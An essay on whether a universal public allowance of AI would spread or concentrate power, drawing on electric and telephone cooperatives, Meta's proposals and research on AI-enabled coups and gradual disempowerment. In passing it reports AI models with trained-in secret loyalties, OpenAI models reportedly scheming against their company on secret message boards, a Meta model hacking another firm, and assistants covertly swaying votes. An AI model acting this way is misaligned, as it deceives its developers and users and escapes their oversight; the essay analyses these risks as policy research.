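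Low turnout may also mean that members are content, and proxies do let people who can't attend a meeting take part. Smith rejects both defences and points out that postal ballots would serve absent members just as well. The turnout figures are harder to dismiss than the rest of the evidence, but the article argues for reform and relies partly on individual cases and organisers' complaints, so it can't show how common the worst abuses are.

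Cooperatives can reform, though it may take a scandal. Pedernales Electric Cooperative in Texas, whose directors had served for up to 40 years, abolished proxy voting after revelations of theft and under pressure from the state legislature.

An AI cooperative could avoid some of these faults from the start by letting members vote online, giving each person one vote, limiting directors' terms and refusing long contracts with a single supplier. It would also need a rule about heavy use. If 20 of 1,000 members ran agents that each used 100 times as much computing as an ordinary member, those 20 would use two thirds of the total. Keeping votes equal and charging members by use would be fair to both groups, and electric cooperatives were set up this way.

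Members of an AI cooperative would also be freer to leave. A farmer who dislikes the local electric cooperative usually has no other supplier, while a dissatisfied AI user can open a different app. That would keep the board attentive, but it could also put the cooperative out of business. If 20 of lesaker's 60 users left for a better model, each remaining user's share of a $40,000 yearly bill would rise from $667 to $1,000. Renting servers at first, as Schneider suggests, would let the bill shrink along with the membership.

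## Would universal access counter concentrated power?

Under a universal service law, most people would get AI from a company or a government, without the vote that a cooperative gives its members. Whether this access would still spread power depends on how AI concentrates it. Researchers have described several mechanisms, and a public allowance of AI would affect each differently.

### Command of the strongest systems

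Anyone who seizes a country needs thousands of soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and those people can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check by letting a leader replace them with AI systems that obey. The paper warns about AI systems that serve one person instead of the law, secret loyalties trained into models, and small groups with exclusive access to the most capable models.

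A household allowance of AI might help citizens organise against a coup, but the plotters would probably have stronger systems, and the allowance would not make an army's AI less obedient. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing powerful capabilities among several independent institutions so that each can check the others. For example, a parliament's auditors could use a top model to look for hidden loyalties in software that the defence ministry wants to buy. Perhaps a few thousand people would need this access, and the quality of their model would matter far more than the number of users.

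### When employers and governments need people less

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can threaten a government's hold on power by voting or rebelling. If AI did most of the work, the first reason would largely disappear, and people without an income would find it harder to press their demands.

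Drago and Laine compare this future to countries that live on oil or minerals, whose rulers can neglect the public because they don't depend on its taxes. But such countries differ widely. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Eibl and Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 a person, and each was ruled by a single autocrat for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers decide how much to spend on the public according to the threats they see to their own position. Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, has saved more than $300,000 for each citizen.

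These cases suggest that people can keep a share of wealth they don't produce if their rulers have to answer to them. An AI allowance would help if it made people better at organising, voting and taking officials to court. It would do less for their bargaining power at work. If an AI system can do a $60,000-a-year job for $20,000 a year, the employer can still buy it even if the employee has a free chatbot.

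Drago and Laine propose making strong AI cheap enough for the employee to use too, perhaps to start a competing business. They worry about a period when a system costs about $20,000 a year, which a company can easily justify and most individuals can't. That is roughly a thousand times the $19 per daily user in South Korea's budget, so a basic allowance would not come close to covering it. They also want developers to build tools that people direct instead of agents that work alone, though they accept that this would only delay the problem. Drago has a business interest in the argument. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), he co-founded Workshop Labs, a company that promotes a privacy-preserving approach to AI.

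### Institutions that run without people

People could also lose influence without a coup or deliberate plan. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both depend on human labour. A tax office needs clerks, and an army needs recruits whose families it can't mistreat too badly. Competition pushes each institution to hand more decisions to AI, which is faster and cheaper. Elections might continue while ministers rely on AI to tell them what the law is and how to change it.

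Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen in a country that is rich, safe and well run, where most people would see little reason to object. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and people could no longer afford even necessities.

Access to AI could slow this process or speed it up. With a good assistant, a citizen could work out what a 2,000-page bill would do to their pension. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that represent a person's interests accurately and can keep up with other AI systems. But if citizens let AI write their comments on a new regulation and the agency lets AI read them, the consultation could run smoothly with little human thought on either side.

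*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption looks reasonable at the moment. Their assumption that institutions will give up human judgement so readily is more doubtful, since a law can require a human judge even where a machine would be cheaper. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that keep such laws to fall behind those that don't, but that is still a prediction.

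### The best case for wide access

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues for wide distribution of AI in *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026. He gives the example of a superintelligent lawyer, meaning one far more capable than any human. If only one person had such a lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong. If everyone had one, he says, courts would decide cases more fairly than they do now, when the side with more money often has the better lawyer.

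Outside court, a small shop could use AI to check a supplier's contract before signing it. A local newspaper could use it to search years of council minutes, as Bajour already does with parliamentary transcripts in Basel. Drago and Laine imagine a public website where AI matches the companies that lobbied for a bill to the changes they probably wanted. A reporter can do this by hand for one bill, but nobody has time to do it for every bill.

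Local governments might gain the most, because they often negotiate with companies that have far more lawyers. Meta is building a large data centre in Richland Parish, Louisiana, and reports that extra tax revenue from the project paid for a $50,000 bonus for teachers this year. A parish that depends on one company for that much money is in a weak position when the company asks for something. A capable assistant, preferably not Meta's, could at least tell the council what other towns got in similar deals.

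A legal right to AI would also free people from having to please whoever provides it. An employee who uses the company's AI account loses access when they leave the job, and may not want to ask it about unpaid overtime. People who get AI through a free promotion depend on the provider's marketing plans. A legally guaranteed allowance would be harder to take away.

Zuckerberg's plan offers less than that. Meta promises free versions of its AI for billions of people and an auction for those who want more computing power, so that it goes to whatever people "collectively find most valuable". But an auction measures value by what people can pay. An investment firm might bid $50 for an hour of computing it hardly needs, while a tenant facing eviction can offer only $2. A universal allowance would set aside some computing for the tenant before the bidding starts.

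Meta would profit if governments accepted the rest of the argument. Zuckerberg says that most rival labs build AI for companies and governments, so power will favour individuals if Meta leads. He also opposes policies that would delay American model releases by even a month. The trade publication PPC Land notes that his essay never mentions advertising, Meta's main source of income. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay appeared days after a Meta model hacked another company. The lawyer example is a good argument regardless of who makes it, but it doesn't show that Meta should be the supplier.

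### Use without control

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher quoted by Shimabukuro (2026), objects that a balance of power among a system's users is different from a balance of power over the system. If everyone's assistant runs on Meta's computers under Meta's licences, he writes, people have "home ownership in a company town". Garrido-Merchán makes a similar distinction by defining a commons as a resource that its users govern together. A free service open to everyone is not a commons if its users can't help to change the rules.

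Universal access leaves the supplier in control of the service, but it can still give users power over others. A tenant who uses Meta's AI to recover a deposit has gained power over the landlord, even if they have gained none over Meta. The supplier's control becomes a problem when it has a stake in the dispute, or when so many people depend on the service that small changes have large effects. If an assistant with 50 million adult users persuaded one in 200 of them to change their vote, it would change 250,000 votes, and no individual user would notice anything odd.

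Competition is the usual reply, since users who can leave have some power over their supplier. Several brands are not enough if they all run on the same model, because a hidden bias in that model would reach every brand's customers. Users also need to be able to take their past conversations, settings and agents' instructions with them. Phone companies in America have to let customers keep their numbers when they switch. Without a similar rule for AI, people would be reluctant to leave an assistant that had learned about them for years.

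An independent board is another possible check. Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve safety criteria for model releases and review whether each release meets them. Zuckerberg writes that nobody, including him, should decide alone how superintelligence is released, but he acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled. A founder with most of the votes can replace the directors. Their new power covers only model releases, so it would not help a user who objected to a price rise or a closed account. Tech Policy Press finds his talk of balance hard to reconcile with Meta's record, including his 2023 order that every group outside engineering become leaner. A board meant to protect the public would need members the company could not appoint or dismiss.

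### The supplier can watch

An assistant that manages someone's health, money and work has access to more information about them than a telephone company ever had. In Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg says Meta's future agents will have far stronger privacy protections than its current ones. Meta describes a fully private mode in which even the company could not see a user's information, and compares it to encrypted messages on WhatsApp.

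The comparison with WhatsApp is helpful but incomplete, because WhatsApp only has to carry an encrypted message from one phone to another, whereas an AI model has to read a question to answer it. One solution, which Drago and Laine also recommend, is confidential computing. The user's device sends the encrypted question to a chip, which decrypts it in a sealed area that the data centre's staff can't read. Before sending anything, the device can check which program the chip is running. People who need more certainty can run a smaller model on their own computer.

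Privacy of this kind would stop a company or government from reading the questions, but not from changing how the model answers them. Outside testers would still need to ask the same questions every month and publish any differences in the answers. A private mode could even make manipulation harder to investigate, because investigators could check only the real conversations that users volunteered.

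### Who gains from the subsidy

A universal scheme might strengthen the largest suppliers. If the scheme cost $1.9 billion a year, the estimate for a basic American service, and 70% of users chose the same company, that company would receive about $1.3 billion a year. It would also gain millions of users who had learned to use its assistant and might later pay for more. New companies would struggle to attract these users, particularly if the government set complicated conditions for joining the scheme.

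Letting users choose their supplier and switch at any time, as Frazier proposes, would reduce this problem. A law could go further by lowering the payment per user to any company that serves more than, say, 40% of users. This would punish a company for being popular, which would be hard to defend if its service was simply better. Simple rules for new suppliers would have fewer drawbacks. Using open models for part of the service would also help, since Drago and Laine expect them to keep pressure on the big companies' prices.

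None of this would undo the concentration that already exists. At best, the scheme would avoid adding to it.

### The state as patron

Paying for AI with public money gives the state some power over those who use it. Kulveit and colleagues make this point about redistribution in general. A government funded by its citizens' taxes depends on their work and cooperation, which gives it a reason to listen to them. If it instead taxes AI companies and supports citizens with the money, they become more reliant on the government while it has less reason to listen to them.

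The danger increases with the value of what the government provides. Few people would change their vote to keep a $19 chatbot, but someone whose agent files their taxes, books their medical appointments and claims their benefits would have much more to lose if an official could suspend it. South Korea plans to link its agents to government systems, which will make them more useful and leave users with more to lose.

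A law could reduce the state's leverage by making the allowance a right that only a court can suspend. To separate payment from use, the government could issue each person a digital voucher that proves they are entitled to AI without revealing who they are. Officials then could not match names to questions, and the supplier could not report a critic. An independent board could decide appeals. All of these protections depend on working courts and elections, so they are weakest under repressive governments, where people need them most. There, a model running on a person's own laptop would be safer than any public assistant.

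### When the best models stay inside

A government can't give people models that companies won't release. Meta says the most dangerous scenario for a balance of power is one in which leading labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves. How much withholding models would weaken a public allowance depends on how much an advantage in AI is worth. Drago and Laine know of no general argument for either increasing or diminishing returns to intelligence.

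Suppose a landlord and a tenant have equally good cases and the landlord uses 100 times as much AI. Each side's chance of winning is proportional to the strength of the argument it presents.

| What ten times as much AI does to an argument | Landlord's advantage | Tenant's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Makes it 1.2 times as strong | 1.44 to 1 | 41% |
| Makes it twice as strong | 4 to 1 | 20% |
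| Makes it ten times as strong | 100 to 1 | 1% |

A tenant's dispute over a deposit is probably close to the first row, because the law is short and there are few facts to argue about. A modest allowance would give the tenant most of what they need. Financial trading and the search for software flaws are closer to the last row, because whoever is first takes most of the gain. Giving everyone an ordinary model would change very little in those contests.

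AI that improves itself could make the gap much wider. Zuckerberg raises this problem, and suggests that such a system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same electricity. He proposes that Meta and other companies devote most of their computing to goals that people choose. Suppose they give the public 95% of the world's AI computing and a self-improving system the other 5%. If that system becomes 100 times as efficient, its 5% will produce more than five times as much intelligence as the public's 95%. The public would stay ahead only if the company running the system shared the improvement, so sharing discoveries would matter more than how companies divide their chips. South Korea's 2027 plans do not even devote most of the computing to public use, since most of the chips are for developing models.

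Zuckerberg also proposes that labs give the government early versions of new models so that it can repair weaknesses in critical systems. This would end the labs' exclusive access to their best models, but it would also give the executive branch capabilities that courts, legislators and the public lack. According to Shimabukuro, Goertzel counts privileged access for defence and intelligence agencies among the limits on Zuckerberg's "everyone". Early access for the government alone could pose a greater risk of a coup than no early access at all. Giving the legislature's auditors the same access at the same time would make the proposal safer.

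### Dangerous abilities

Wide access could also give more people the means to do serious harm. Zuckerberg responds to concerns about hacking by arguing that everyone's software becomes safer if everyone has strong security tools, and that the police and army will have more computing power than criminals. He may be right in the long run, but attackers have an advantage while old systems remain in use. If a new model finds a flaw in hospital software, a criminal can exploit it the same night, while the hospital may need six weeks to test and install a fix.

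His reply is weaker for biology. A person can't protect themselves from an engineered virus by having an AI that could design another one. Meta accepts that labs should keep reducing this risk, but it prefers controlling physical materials and approving treatments faster over limiting what people can learn. It also points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and that attacks have been rare. That is a fair point about the past, when making them took more skill than it might with AI's help.

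Drago and Laine, who also favour wide access, take the danger more seriously. They want DNA companies to screen their orders, cities to monitor wastewater for new diseases, and public buildings to clean the air with ultraviolet light. One of their reasons is that they expect governments to take central control of AI after a disaster caused by it, and they doubt that governments would later give up that control. On this view, people who want to spread AI widely should be the strongest supporters of defences against its misuse.

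Universal access can also coexist with restrictions, because people can get help appealing against a benefits decision without everyone getting help with viruses. But whoever decides who may use the restricted tools holds a form of power.

The newsletter Platformer agrees that concentrated AI power is frightening but criticises Zuckerberg for worrying about who might monopolise AI when people might lose control of it altogether. It cites recent revelations that OpenAI models had schemed against the company for months on secret message boards. Zuckerberg expects billions of personal agents to keep one another in check, but this would work only if the agents were really different, because copies of the same model might all fail in the same way. Drago and Laine think that giving many people capable AI would make it harder for a rogue system to take over, unless that system could improve itself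 extremely quickly.

### What the older networks changed

The electricity and telephone programmes offer a limited test of these arguments. The REA's loans let farmers form their own suppliers and bargain over wholesale prices, which gave them some power over the utilities. But the loans did not force holding companies to sell their shares, and Congress had to pass a separate law to do that.

Telephone subsidies did even less to weaken the supplier. Cheap rural service existed alongside AT&T's monopoly for decades, until competition and the company's break-up ended the monopoly.

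People with telephones still gained power over others. A farmer could call three grain buyers before selling, no matter who owned the line, and AT&T had no say in which buyer the farmer chose. An AI supplier could influence that choice, so users can't count on the same benefit unless the law limits how the supplier may shape the answers. Wider service didn't break up the companies that controlled the telephone and electricity industries, though we can't be sure from two American industries what will happen with AI.

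### When access would shift power

Access to AI would help people most in disputes with someone other than the AI supplier, when they mainly lack advice and an institution has to respond to them. Tenants, patients and small firms are often in this position, as are councils facing a large company. The institution also has to be able to handle the extra work. If AI helps 30,000 tenants a year file sound claims in a court that can hear 10,000 a year, each year's claims will take three years to hear, and a landlord with money can afford to wait. Drago and Laine want governments to make courts and legislatures faster, and a universal AI scheme would make that more urgent.

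To give people some power over the supplier as well, a law would need several more conditions:

- Users can choose between suppliers whose models are independent of one another, and can take their records and agents with them.
- Neither the supplier nor the government can read private conversations or cut someone off without an appeal to an independent body.
- The guaranteed service improves as the best public models do, and outside testers publish how it behaves.
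- Auditors, courts and legislators can use models as strong as those of the companies and agencies they oversee.

A real choice of supplier is probably the most valuable of these for ordinary users, because it gives them a way out of problems that lawmakers did not foresee. It is also one of the hardest to keep, since only a few companies can afford to train the strongest models. An open model that another host could run would at least limit how badly a supplier could treat its users.

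Even a scheme that met all these conditions would have little effect where the strongest system wins outright, where people have lost their bargaining power as workers, or where a leader no longer needs human soldiers. Those cases need competition law, a public claim on the income from AI, and strict rules for military systems. An AI allowance could help citizens campaign for such laws, but Congress would have to pass them separately, as it did to regulate the utility holding companies.
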